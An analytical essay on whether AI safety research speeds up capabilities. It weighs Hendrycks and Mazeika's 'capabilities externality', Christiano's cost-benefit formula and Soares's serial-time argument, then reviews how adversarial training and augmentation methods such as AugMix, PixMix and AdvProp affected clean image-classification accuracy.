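"Externality" is an odd word for a test that is supposed to ignore researchers' goals. Economists use it for costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction, such as smoke from a factory. Hendrycks and Mazeika use it for a side effect, and whether something is a side effect depends on what the researchers were trying to do.

Taken literally, the term "capabilities externality" applies to only one of the two teams' papers, although the method and the tables are identical. The team trying to prevent accidents gained two points of clean accuracy as a side effect, so its paper has a capabilities externality. The team trying to top the ImageNet rankings was aiming for those two points, and its side effect was robustness.

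One can repair the definition fairly easily by dropping the idea of a side effect and reporting the change in general capabilities that comes with a change in the safety metric. Both papers then get the same pair of numbers. The definition no longer refers to anyone's private reasons, and the word "externality" indicates only that the reader is interested in safety first.

Aims still matter earlier, when people decide which metrics measure safety. Accuracy on adversarially altered photographs is a safety metric partly because people who wanted to prevent accidents and abuse adopted it as one. An advertising company could care about the same metric because such photographs get past its filters. Once the field settles on its metrics, though, anyone can apply them without asking about the motives behind a particular paper.

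The repaired definition also lets readers notice safety gains in capabilities papers, if somebody measures safety. Capabilities researchers often have no reason to measure it, and nobody is asking them to report "safety externalities".

### Three rules for choosing projects

Measuring both effects does not tell a researcher which project to choose. People in this debate have proposed three rules.

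Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest improving the balance between safety and general capabilities or, "so to speak", a safety-capabilities ratio. For researchers who want to be more cautious, they suggest avoiding gains in general capabilities altogether. Christiano prefers to subtract the cost of faster AI progress from the benefit of the safety work:

$$\text{value}=\text{safety progress}-X\times\text{acceleration}$$

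$X$ is the amount of safety progress that would make up for one unit of acceleration. If $X$ is 3, a project that speeds up AI by one unit has to deliver more than three units of safety progress to be worth doing.

Christiano illustrated the disagreement with two imaginary projects. The clean project produces 1 unit of safety and no capabilities, while the mixed project produces 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities. Each unit takes a similar amount of labour to discover. He thought the mixed project was better.

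If one unit of capabilities causes one unit of acceleration, the clean project is worth 1 and the mixed project is worth $10-X$. The mixed project is better than the clean one only if $X$ is less than 9, and it does more harm than good if $X$ is greater than 10.

The ratio is less straightforward. It could mean each project's own ratio, which is 10 for the mixed project and undefined for the clean one, because its capabilities gain is zero. If an undefined ratio counts as infinitely good, the clean project wins, but so would any project with a tiny safety gain and no capabilities gain. A project's own ratio also ignores its size, so a project with 1 unit of safety and 0.1 of capabilities gets the same 10 as one with 100 and 10.

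The ratio could instead mean the balance of safety to capabilities across the whole field, which is closer to how Hendrycks and Mazeika describe their goal. Suppose the field has produced 100 units of safety and 1,000 of capabilities, a ratio of 0.1. The mixed project then does better than the clean one, because it raises the ratio to about 0.110 and the clean project raises it only to 0.101.

| Rule | Clean project (1 safety, 0 capabilities) | Mixed project (10 safety, 1 capabilities) | Better choice |
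|---|---|---|---|
| Highest ratio within the project | Undefined, or infinite | 10 | Clean, if infinite |
| Largest rise in the field's ratio, starting from 100 to 1,000 | 0.100 to 0.101 | 0.100 to about 0.110 | Mixed |
| No capabilities gain | Allowed | Forbidden | Clean |
| Safety minus $X$ times acceleration | 1 | $10-X$ | Mixed if $X$ is below 9, clean if above |

A little algebra connects the field's ratio to Christiano's formula. If the field has $S$ units of safety and $K$ of capabilities, and a project adds $s$ and $k$, the ratio changes by

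$$\frac{S+s}{K+k}-\frac{S}{K}=\frac{s-\frac{S}{K}\,k}{K+k}$$

For a project that is small compared with the field, the denominator hardly matters. Ranking projects by how much they improve the field's ratio is then the same as using Christiano's formula with $X$ set to the field's current ratio, $S/K$, which is 0.1 in the example.

There is no obvious reason why the right $X$ should equal the current ratio. The current ratio would be right if the world needed a fixed amount of safety research before capabilities reached some dangerous level, and if the rest of the field kept producing safety and capabilities research in the same proportions. A unit of capabilities would then use up the time in which others would have produced 0.1 units of safety. But governments, companies and the public could also use that time to prepare, and losing their preparations would be a further harm.

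Christiano made a rough guess at this larger harm in a comment on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. He guessed that between 1% and 10% of AI researchers work on existential safety, and that speeding up capabilities by a month is about ten times as bad as speeding up safety research by a month is good.

If those guesses are right and safety researchers are 1% to 10% of the field, a month of safety research takes that fraction of the labour in a month of capabilities research. Multiplying by ten gives an $X$ of about 0.1 to 1 in the units of his example, far below the 9 at which the choice changes. Someone who accepted his estimate of the field's size would prefer the clean project only if they thought losing a month was 90 to 900 times as bad as gaining a month of safety research was good.

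(Christiano also thought safety researchers speed up capabilities only about a tenth as much as they would by working on them directly. Together, his guesses put the cost of the spillover at 1% to 10% of the value of the safety work.)

These numbers are guesses, and the units are artificial, since nobody has a scale for comparing ten discoveries about robustness with one about accuracy. But the calculation shows what people have to disagree about. A researcher who would give up ten units of safety to avoid one unit of capabilities needs to believe that time is extremely valuable, or that the research would not really produce ten units of safety.

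### Soares on serial time

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the theory of AI alignment, believes time is very valuable. He says he occasionally hears people defend their research by saying it advances alignment more than it advances capabilities. He thinks most such research does more harm than good.

His reason is that adding people cannot speed up some research. He gives a toy model in which aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities or better, takes 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people are available.

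If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish the pieces of work that take 25 years. If someone's research brings AGI two years closer, nobody can finish those pieces in the 24 years left. That is a disaster even if the same research completes all 900 person-years of the other work.

In Christiano's formula $X$ is a constant, but in this model the harm from acceleration depends on how much time there is to spare. If AGI were 30 years away, losing two years would still leave enough time, and 900 person-years of alignment work would easily justify the loss. So in this model a favourable ratio can be fatal only if the slow work is already close to running out of time.

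Christiano disagreed that alignment progress is serial while capabilities progress can happen in parallel, and said Soares had presented no evidence or argument for the claim. This is a little harsh, because Soares did appeal to the history of science. He thinks people such as Einstein needed years of concentrated work to rebuild a subject's basic ideas, and that new ways of seeing a problem sometimes had to wait for a new generation. But examples from physics and mathematics are weak evidence about alignment, which may not need that kind of breakthrough. Experiments with adversarial training look much more like work that many teams can do at once, so on Soares's view they would be a poor reason to give up time.

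Soares is more favourable to some theoretical research on how agents reason, even though it too might advance capabilities. He thinks a larger share of its progress is serial, and that the people doing it are more likely to avoid publishing record-breaking results. The second reason makes researchers' habits and intentions relevant again, as evidence of the research's likely effects.

### Why a cruder rule might work better

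Hendrycks accepts that the underlying goal is to improve the safety-capabilities ratio, but he thinks researchers should aim for minimal gains in general capabilities when they choose projects. He relies on philosophers' distinction between a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an action right, and a decision procedure, which is what people should use to decide. For example, a utilitarian may believe that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness, and still advise people to keep their promises without calculating each time.

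He gives several reasons for a similar gap here. The effects are uncertain, companies have large incentives to build superhuman models, competitors pressure one another, and researchers are prone to motivated reasoning. He also wants a rule that works for many researchers, and measurably avoiding capabilities gains is easier to check than a promise that a particular gain will reduce risk later.

The worked example shows why this could matter. Suppose a team expects the mixed project to yield 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities, but it really yields 2 and 3. Its value is then $2-3X$, which is less than the clean project's 1 whenever $X$ is above one third. Even at the low values of $X$ that Christiano's guesses imply, an optimistic team could make the wrong choice, while a team that simply avoided capabilities gains would not.

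*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* gives a related reason for caution about deliberately advancing capabilities. Money and prestige favour capabilities work, so people will find arguments for it faster than arguments against it, and one group can act on a bad argument without anyone else's agreement. A researcher who had worked on alignment at DeepMind replied that he had not felt these incentives there. The pressures he listed instead included discomfort at contributing to a catastrophe and his peers' approval of safety work. So the bias may be strong in some places and weak, or even reversed, in others.

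Under a rule of avoiding capabilities gains, someone must decide how small a gain is acceptable, because measured gains are rarely exactly zero. The rule also treats a project with an enormous safety gain and a slight capabilities gain the same as one that simply makes models more powerful. Christiano argued that if safety researchers gave up 30% of possible topics, they would lose considerably more than 30% of their output, because more of them would crowd into the remaining topics. He guessed that the loss would be at least two to four times as bad as scaling everything down evenly.

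He also thought capabilities spillover was a poor candidate for a firm prohibition. People have good reasons to follow some moral rules without calculating the consequences, but he did not think most of those reasons apply here. He wanted estimates, and said he had seen no reasonable ones that supported so much emphasis on spillover.

Hendrycks describes minimal externalities as a standard that researchers may not always meet. The posts on pragmatic AI safety say that capabilities gains might become acceptable if safety research ever became impossible without them. The posts also do not recommend making models worse on purpose, since developers would be less likely to use the resulting methods.

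The best rule may also depend on what a researcher would otherwise be doing. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide to possible projects aimed mostly at capabilities researchers, recommends work that advances both capabilities and alignment. It starts from an assumption close to Hendrycks and Mazeika's, that capabilities research will go ahead anyway. Suppose someone is about to produce 10 units of capabilities and no safety, and can be persuaded to add 5 units of safety. That is an improvement whatever the value of $X$, but a ban on capabilities gains forbids both projects. A safety researcher who moved from the clean project to the same joint work would add 10 units of capabilities, which would be a bad exchange at an $X$ of 1.

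### If robustness became the best route to accuracy

Hendrycks has applied the effect test to adversarial robustness research. He wrote that if this research became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, many capabilities researchers would take it up, and safety researchers should then work on other things. In his view, whether research counts as safety work should depend partly on its experimental results.

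He did not think this had happened. When he wrote, he believed that improving adversarial robustness lowered ImageNet accuracy, which made it a good topic for safety researchers under any of the three rules. But a defence could come to count as capabilities research without any change in its purpose, or even in how well it worked against attackers.

His advice depends on how neglected a method is, as well as on the harm of advancing it. Once thousands of people have a commercial reason to work on a method, one more safety researcher adds little. This is persuasive as long as the newcomers do the safety work too, but they might not, since a team that wants accuracy has little reason to test its network against strong attacks. In that case, a safety researcher might do best to stay and work on the strong attacks that the newcomers ignore.

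Following his advice also requires noticing when the results have changed. The effect on accuracy varies with the network and the data, so a researcher has to check what particular defences did to clean accuracy, and under what conditions.

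## Robustness research that raised clean accuracy

An early gain in clean accuracy came from a paper written mainly to explain why adversarial examples exist. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are easy to fool because they behave too much like linear functions. They used that idea to develop an attack fast enough to run at every training step, which made adversarial training practical.

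The first digit network had 240 units in each layer and was already trained with dropout, which switches off random units so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. With adversarial training, its ordinary error fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, a small drop that could plausibly be due to chance.

The enlarged network had 1,600 units per layer. Trained without attacked images, it had an error of 1.14%, worse than the small network's. With them, its error averaged 0.782% over five training runs, four at 0.77% and one at 0.83%. Although these results are for ordinary digits, the team decided how long to train by watching the error on attacked digits, because the error on ordinary ones had levelled off and no longer showed when to stop.

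With adversarial training, the enlarged network made about 36 fewer mistakes in 10,000 than it did without. But nobody would have chosen the enlarged network without adversarial training, so it is fairer to compare the best network from each kind of training, which gives a difference of about 16. The enlarged network's average error rate with adversarial training was the best published result on this version of the task, in which networks can't use information about which pixels are neighbours. Goodfellow and colleagues nevertheless called it statistically indistinguishable from the 0.79% that another method had reached, so any capabilities spillover from the paper barely improved on the previous best result.

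Nøkland (2015), in *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient*, proposed adversarial training as a regulariser in its own right, a way to keep a network from overfitting. Nøkland trained two kinds of network only on adversarially altered images of digits and reported error rates of 0.95% and 0.78%, compared with 1.60% and 1.40% for ordinary training. The figures for ordinary training came from earlier papers, and the 1.60% was for a smaller network, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

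Nøkland also tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its effect on clean accuracy depended on how the images were prepared, which had nothing to do with attackers. Adversarial training reduced a convolutional network's error from 14.50% to 13.62% with one preparation method, but raised the same network's error from 15.65% to 17.09% with a simpler one.

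### Why attacked images can reduce ordinary mistakes

Suppose most of the sevens in a training set happen to have a faint grey smudge in one corner. A network that overfits might learn to identify sevens by the smudge, which won't help it with new sevens. A small attack can remove the smudge or add one to a different digit, so a network trained on attacked images has to learn features that are harder to change.

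Goodfellow and colleagues worked this out exactly for logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. Take labels $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, weights $w$ and a constant $b$. The ordinary loss on an image $x$ is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m=y(w\cdot x+b)$ is the margin, a number that is large when the classifier is confidently right. An attacker who may shift every pixel by $\epsilon$ can lower the margin by exactly $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Training on attacked images therefore means minimising

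$$\log\!\left(1+e^{\,\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1-m}\right)$$

Every weight is now penalized, so training tends to shrink weights on pixels that carry little information. Once the margin is well above the most an attacker can subtract, the loss is close to zero and the penalty practically disappears.

L1 weight decay, an older regulariser, adds the same sum of weights to the loss as a separate penalty, which continues to apply however good the classifier becomes. Goodfellow and colleagues applied it to the first layer of a digit-recognition network. Even with a penalty coefficient a hundred times smaller than the $\epsilon$ in their attacks, the network got stuck at more than 5% error on its training set.

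The formula also shows why adversarial training makes a poor fit worse: a classifier that can't reach a comfortable margin never escapes the cost.

### Virtual adversarial training

If the benefit comes from preventing overfitting, researchers with no interest in attackers have a reason to use the method. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues opened *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) by calling overfitting a serious problem, and they named overfitting as their subject again in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017). Neither abstract mentions defending a system against attackers.

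Their method differs from adversarial training in how it chooses the attack. Adversarial training looks for the small change to an image that moves the network furthest from the correct label. Virtual adversarial training looks for the small change $r$ that most alters the network's own current prediction, whatever that prediction is. It then adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} D\big[\,p(y\mid x,\hat\theta),\;p(y\mid x+r,\theta)\,\big]$$

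$D$ measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are, $\hat\theta$ is the network's current weights, and the sum runs over $N$ images. The penalty trains the network to give nearly the same answer for an image and for its close neighbours. The formula contains no correct labels, so the method also works on unlabelled images, which adversarial training can't use.

On digits, the 2017 paper reported an error of 1.11% for ordinary training and 0.64% for virtual adversarial training. Two forms of adversarial training on the same design of network got 0.79% and 0.71%. Miyato and colleagues also changed the images in random directions, without looking for the most damaging one, and got 0.84%. On CIFAR-10, the error was 6.67% with ordinary training, 6.30% with random changes and 5.81% with virtual adversarial training. About half of the improvement, somewhat more on digits and somewhat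 less on CIFAR-10, therefore came from random changes, which don't involve attacking the network.

The attacks had a larger advantage over random changes when labels were scarce. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and the rest unlabelled, the error was 18.56% with random changes and 14.87% with virtual adversarial training.

These papers are capabilities research by their stated aim, and also by the strict effect test, because clean accuracy rose. The word "adversarial" in their titles might lead a reader to take them for safety papers.

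### The loss of accuracy on ImageNet

Researchers had mostly tried adversarial training on small problems, such as recognising digits, before Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied it to ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They trained an Inception v3 network on 50 machines. In the abstract, they give two purposes for adversarial training, to make a model more robust to attack "or to reduce its test error on clean inputs", though their experiments were mainly about defence.

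Kurakin and colleagues replaced half the images in each batch with attacked versions, and gave each attacked image less weight than a clean one, so that attacked images made up about 23% of the loss. Clean accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.6%, and from 78.7% to 78.1% in a deeper version of the network. They pointed out that in the earlier results, by contrast, adversarial training had improved accuracy on the test set.

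They explained the difference by splitting the error into two parts:

$$\text{test error}=\text{training error}+(\text{test error}-\text{training error})$$

A regulariser narrows the gap between training and test error, but it can also raise the training error. In Nøkland's digit experiments, the error on clean training images fell to zero even though the networks trained only on attacked images, so the attacks added no training error and could only help by narrowing the gap. The best ImageNet networks of the time still made many mistakes on their own training images, so a regulariser could raise their training error by more than it narrowed the gap.

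Kurakin and colleagues recommended adversarial training when a model is overfitting and when security against attack matters. They expected a small loss of clean accuracy only in the second case.

The loss of clean accuracy was small partly because the defence was narrow. It raised accuracy against the strongest single-step attacks the team tried from 29.5% to 73.9%. Under one multi-step attack of the same size, the defended network classified 1.5% of images correctly, compared with 0.7% for the undefended one. The team also tried training on multi-step attacks, but the network did not become robust and its clean accuracy fell significantly.

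Later researchers did get robustness to stronger attacks, and paid much more for it. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, cite drops in clean accuracy of about 10 points on CIFAR-10 and about 15 on ImageNet. In their own test, training a newer network, EfficientNet-B3, only on attacks with several steps reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 81.7% to 78.2%. That is a much smaller loss than 15 points, so the usual figure is not a fixed price. The network and the strength of the attacks both affect it. (Xie and colleagues then found a way to turn the loss into a gain, by keeping separate normalisation statistics for clean and attacked images.)

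### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

If Kurakin's explanation is right and the trouble is that networks fit ImageNet poorly, a large enough network might resist attacks without losing any clean accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued that this is impossible for some data, even with unlimited training examples and the best possible classifier.

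They first varied the amount of training data. With few examples, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, especially on digits. The benefit shrank as they added examples, and eventually the adversarially trained networks became less accurate on clean data than ordinary ones. With the full training sets, training against stronger attacks led to lower clean accuracy. This held even for digits, where Goodfellow and colleagues had found a gain using the full set, so the choice of network and attack probably matters here too.

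Tsipras and colleagues then built a simple artificial problem in which they could prove the trade-off. A classifier has to tell two classes apart, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, from $d+1$ features:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,1)$$

The first feature is strongly predictive but sometimes wrong. Each of the others is nearly useless alone, because its average, $\eta y$, is tiny compared with its random variation. Suppose the classes are two species of bird. The first feature, $x_1$, is the bird's shape, which indicates the right species 95% of the time, and the others are thousands of faint texture details. Averaging all the texture details cancels most of the randomness, and if $\eta$ is at least $3/\sqrt{d}$, the average identifies the species more than 99% of the time.

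Now let an attacker shift every feature by $2\eta$. This is far too little to disguise the shape. But it moves the average of each texture from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, so that all the textures together point to the wrong species. The theorem says that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has accuracy under this attack of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For $p=0.95$, this upper bound is $19\delta$. A classifier that is 99% accurate on clean birds gets at most 19% right under attack, and one that is 96% accurate gets at most 76%.

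If 50 out of 1,000 birds have a misleading shape, a classifier that makes at most 10 mistakes must get at least 40 of those 50 right, which it can only do by relying on texture over shape. When the attacker reverses the textures of the other 950 birds, each looks exactly like a bird of the other species with a misleading shape. The classifier again relies on texture at least 80% of the time, so it gets at most 190 of those 950 birds right.

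A classifier that uses only the shape scores 95% with or without the attack. Full robustness on this problem therefore lowers clean accuracy by about five points, and more data can't reduce that drop.

The proof depends on how Tsipras and colleagues set up the problem. The strong feature has to be imperfect, because with $p=1$ the shape alone would give perfect accuracy and robustness. The remaining information has to lie in features that a small attack can reverse, and the attack has to be large enough to reverse them. An attacker limited to less than $\eta$ can weaken the textures, but they still indicate, on average, the right species. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that they implicitly assumed no classifier is both robust and very accurate.

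Photographs may not be like this, because people recognise objects in them and don't notice the attacks. This suggests that a robust and accurate classifier exists, although Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best networks on some benchmarks. The theorem shows that a permanent trade-off is possible. The experiments are consistent with such a trade-off on real images, but networks that are too small or attacks that are needlessly strong could also explain the results.

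### Training on distorted pictures

The main tool in corruption robustness research is data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the training images. Researchers had long used it to improve ordinary accuracy.

In *AugMix*, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) said they aimed to improve robustness and uncertainty estimates "while maintaining or improving accuracy on standard benchmark datasets". Their method makes three altered versions of a picture, applying one to three random operations, such as rotation, to produce each. It blends the versions in random proportions and then blends the result with the original. An extra term in the loss rewards the network for giving similar answers to the original and two such blends. The team left out operations that resembled the corruptions in ImageNet-C, so that testing on it would measure robustness to unfamiliar corruptions.

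On ImageNet, AugMix improved the corruption score of a ResNet-50 from 80.6 to 68.4 and reduced its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. Some of the clean gain may come from the AugMix network's unusually long training, which took 180 passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, the average clean error of four networks fell from 5.4% to 5.1%, with three improving and one getting worse. Adversarial training raised that average to 17.3%.

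Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *PixMix*, were more explicit about wanting both safety and accuracy. They describe a method that improves many safety measures "simultaneously, in addition to accuracy". PixMix blends training photographs with fractals and with feature visualisations, which are dreamlike pictures that strongly activate particular parts of a network. Clean error fell from 23.9% to 22.6% on ImageNet, from 21.3% to 20.3% on CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes) and from 4.4% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10, a difference of only 20 images. They argue that clean accuracy matters because practitioners may refuse to use a method that makes their model markedly worse in ideal conditions.

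The PixMix paper also compares many kinds of training on ImageNet. Lower is better in both columns.

| Training | Clean error (%) | Corruption score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9 | 78.2 |
| Cutout (hides a patch of each picture) | 22.6 | 76.9 |
| AutoAugment (searches for the alterations that give the highest accuracy) | 22.4 | 73.8 |
| AugMix, without its extra loss term | 22.8 | 71.0 |
| Pictures repainted in other styles | 25.4 | 70.9 |
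| PixMix | 22.6 | 65.8 |
| PixMix with fractals only | 22.0 | 68.2 |
| Adversarial training, every pixel limited separately | 45.5 | 92.6 |
| Adversarial training, total change limited | 37.2 | 85.5 |

AutoAugment, whose purpose is accuracy, beat both AugMix and PixMix on clean images. Cutout tied with PixMix. A company that cared only about clean accuracy already had methods that were as good, so the clean gains from AugMix and PixMix added little to what the field could do. What AugMix and PixMix added was mostly in the right-hand column. (The gains may partly overlap, too. On CIFAR-100, PixMix and another augmentation called CutMix each reached 20.3% error, and together they reached 19.9%.)

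The two PixMix rows are relevant to Hendrycks and Mazeika's question of whether somebody could retune a safety method to increase capabilities. With fractals alone, PixMix had the lowest clean error in the table. Hendrycks and colleagues made the fuller mixture their default, accepting 0.6 points less clean accuracy for a better corruption score. Another team could reverse that choice by removing the non-fractal images from the mixture.

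Adversarial training nearly doubled the clean error in the worst case and also made the networks less robust to corruption. PixMix is a weak defence against attackers. On ImageNet, even a small attack reduced accuracy to zero for every augmentation method the team tested.

In a third paper, *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) combined robustness methods. They wanted to find out which methods help with real changes in images, such as unfamiliar artistic styles. They collected ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, and compared errors on it with errors on ordinary photographs of the same classes. They also introduced DeepAugment, which distorts pictures by passing them through an image-processing network while randomly altering the network's weights and signals.

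| Network and training | Error on ordinary photographs (%) | Error on ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9 | 63.9 |
| With AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 |
| With DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 |
| With AugMix and DeepAugment | 8.0 | 53.2 |
| With adversarial training | 25.1 | 68.6 |
| ResNet-152, a network with three times as many layers | 6.8 | 58.7 |

AugMix and DeepAugment each improved both clean accuracy and accuracy on ImageNet-R, like model C in Hendrycks and Mazeika's diagram. Combining them gave by far the best result on ImageNet-R but removed the gain in clean accuracy, so the combination is close to model B. Under the strict effect test, AugMix alone is capabilities research but AugMix plus DeepAugment is safety research, which is a strange classification because a single experiment can include both methods.

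In the table, AugMix reduced the error on ordinary photographs by 0.8 points, compared with 1.1 points from tripling the number of layers. AugMix's improvement is substantial for a change to the training images, even if accuracy was not the main reason for making that change.

### Vision transformers and newer models

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks, which scan a picture for local patterns. Vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate, later became a common alternative. Herrmann and colleagues developed pyramid adversarial training for vision transformers. Its attack combines changes at several scales, from single pixels to large blocks.

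*Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) aims to improve the performance of vision transformers (ViTs). It reports that the original pyramid method raised clean accuracy by 0.62 points, to 73.52%. Its own version, which learns one set of changes and applies it to every image instead of computing a new attack each time, gained 1.97 points and took 26.6 hours to train instead of 36.5. In a second setting, where ordinary training already reached about 79.8%, it gained only 0.31 or 0.44 points, depending on whether the strength of the attack varied during training. A smaller gain for a better-trained network is expected if the attacks work mainly by preventing overfitting.

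All these scores are out of date as measures of what AI can do. Large vision-language models now answer questions about pictures in ordinary words, and they learn from far larger collections of images than ImageNet. The explanations above lead to different predictions about these models. A model trained on a huge variety of pictures is less likely to overfit, so on Kurakin's account, training on attacked images should improve its accuracy little and might reduce it. A hospital that adapts such a model using a few hundred labelled scans is in a similar situation to the digit experiments, and might see its accuracy rise. If Tsipras and colleagues' problem resembles real photographs, training on strong attacks will reduce accuracy however much data is added. A ResNet-50's score is poor evidence for choosing among these predictions, so a team that adversarially trains a vision-language model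 needs to measure its ordinary performance on the tasks people use it for.

### How often defences raise accuracy

In their posts on pragmatic AI safety, Hendrycks and his co-author claimed that almost no paper on adversarial robustness had improved accuracy, because robustness and accuracy are not positively correlated. Testing this claim properly would require counting how many papers in a random sample improved accuracy. The experiments described here can only show where the claim is likely to hold.

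Adversarial training against strong attacks usually lowers clean accuracy on photographs. It did so in the AugMix, PixMix and *Many Faces* comparisons, in Xie and colleagues' test of EfficientNet-B3, and in Tsipras and colleagues' experiments with full training sets. Even training against the weak attacks that Kurakin and colleagues used lowered accuracy slightly on ImageNet. But adversarial training raised clean accuracy in the digit experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues and Nøkland, and Tsipras and colleagues found gains when training examples were few, especially on digits. In 2019, Xie and colleagues wrote that earlier gains had appeared only on small datasets, or on larger ones when most of the images had no labels.

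Some of the remaining counterexamples depend on how one classifies papers. Virtual adversarial training, the method of Xie and colleagues and the universal pyramid method all train on deliberately harmful changes to images, and all raised accuracy on photographs. The stated aim of all three papers was better accuracy or less overfitting, so they are counterexamples only if robustness papers are identified by technique rather than by stated aim. If they are included, "almost no paper" starts to look too strong.

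This pattern also supports the argument that researchers' aims help predict the effects of their work. Teams that wanted a defence used strong attacks and accepted the loss of clean accuracy, while teams that wanted accuracy adjusted the attacks or the network until it rose. It would have been hard to predict the change in clean accuracy from the technique alone.

The claim applies only to adversarial robustness, not to robustness to corrupted or unfamiliar pictures. AugMix and PixMix each raised ImageNet accuracy by more than a percentage point, which is much too large a gain to attribute to chance in the choice of the 50,000 test images. Hendrycks is the first author of both papers. Neither would count as safety research under a strict ban on capabilities gains, like the one he later recommended for choosing projects. They do much better under a test that weighs safety gains against capabilities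 gains, because their corruption scores improved far more than those of methods with similar clean accuracy.

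## The same technique published with different aims

Comparing work that uses the same technique for different aims would help show how much a researcher's aim matters, as in the imaginary case of two teams that publish identical tables. AugMix and PixMix can't provide this comparison, because their developers wanted both robustness and accuracy. At least two pairs of real papers come fairly close to the imaginary case. In each pair, the earlier paper presented a technique as a defence against attack, and the later one presented nearly the same technique as a way to classify ordinary images more accurately.

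### Separate statistics for clean and attacked images

In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training*, Xie and Yuille (2019) wanted to know which parts of adversarial training make a network robust. They trained a ResNet-152 on ImageNet against attacks that could change each pixel by up to 16 of 255 brightness steps. They tested it with a 2,000-step attack designed to make the network choose a random wrong class. A network trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images classified 20.9% of images correctly under this attack. When they removed the clean images from training, the figure rose to 39.2%.

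Oddly, clean images make a network much easier to fool, and Xie and Yuille suspected that the cause was batch normalisation, a standard component of image classifiers. During training, a network processes images in small groups called batches. At many of its layers, batch normalisation takes each number the network has computed about an image, subtracts the batch's average for that number and divides by its spread. This speeds up training by keeping the numbers in a stable range. After training, the network uses averages and spreads it stored during training.

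This works well if all the images are of a similar kind. But suppose that one of these numbers averages 1 on clean images and 3 on attacked ones. In a batch that is half clean and half attacked, the average is 2, so clean images end up about one unit too low and attacked images one unit too high. Xie and Yuille found that attacked images did produce larger averages and spreads in their network.

Their solution was to keep two sets of normalisation statistics, one for clean images and one for attacked images, while the two kinds of image shared all the other layers. In the version that Xie and colleagues later used for accuracy, one training step goes as follows:

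1. Take a batch of clean images with their labels.
2. Make an attacked copy of each image, running the network with the attacked-image statistics to find the most damaging change.
3. Run the clean images through the network with the clean-image statistics, and compute the loss.
4. Run the attacked copies through the same network with the attacked-image statistics, and compute the loss.
5. Add the two losses and adjust the shared weights to reduce the total.

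Xie and Yuille's network classified 38.3% of attacked images correctly when it used the attacked-image statistics, almost as many as the network trained without clean images. When they replaced batch normalisation with a method that normalises each image separately, the figure was 39.0%, which supports their explanation.

With the clean-image statistics switched on, accuracy on clean images was 79.3%, compared with 78.9% for a network trained only on clean images. Xie and Yuille called this "nearly the same". They had said they would mainly study robustness, and a gain of 0.4 points is only about 200 of the 50,000 test images.

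The network did not have both advantages at once. With the attacked-image statistics, its accuracy on clean images was only 64.4%. Xie and Yuille pointed out that nobody knows at test time whether an image has been attacked, so anyone using the network has to choose in advance which statistics to use.

### AdvProp

Five months later, in November 2019, Xie and Yuille published the same idea with four researchers at Google, under the name AdvProp. They wanted to use adversarial examples to prevent overfitting and raise accuracy on clean images, and called this an "opposite perspective" to the usual view of such examples as a threat. AdvProp is easily mistaken for a defence because it trains on adversarial examples and improves scores on distorted pictures, but after training the researchers discarded the statistics for attacked images and kept only those for clean ones.

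Xie and Yuille's defence paper came first, proposing separate statistics in its original version in June 2019. The April 2020 version of AdvProp does not list that paper among its references. In AdvProp, Xie and colleagues also wrote that, to their knowledge, they were the first to show adversarial examples improving accuracy on a large, fully labelled dataset. Xie and Yuille's table already showed a small improvement of this kind, though they had not been looking for one.

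AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, then one of the best image classifiers, from 84.5% to 85.2%. It raised the accuracy of a larger version, EfficientNet-B8, from 84.8% to 85.5%, the best published result without extra training data. EfficientNet-B8 with AdvProp also beat a network that had nine times as many parameters and had also trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures.

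Both papers include experiments on a ResNet-152, which allow a fairly direct comparison.

| ResNet-152 on ImageNet | Xie and Yuille | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Resisting attacks | Clean accuracy |
| Largest change to a pixel during training | 16 brightness steps | 4 brightness steps |
| Steps used to build each attack | 30 | 5 |
| Clean accuracy with ordinary training | 78.9% | 79.0% |
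| Clean accuracy with separate statistics | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| Accuracy under attack | 38.3%, using the attacked-image statistics | Not reported |

This is what one would expect from the argument from prediction. The researchers who wanted a defence trained their network against strong attacks and tested it under a stronger one, while those who wanted accuracy used weaker attacks and never reported whether the finished network could resist any. Two researchers worked on both projects, so the difference came from each project's immediate aim and not from who did the work. Anyone who classified the papers by reputation would have trouble telling them apart.

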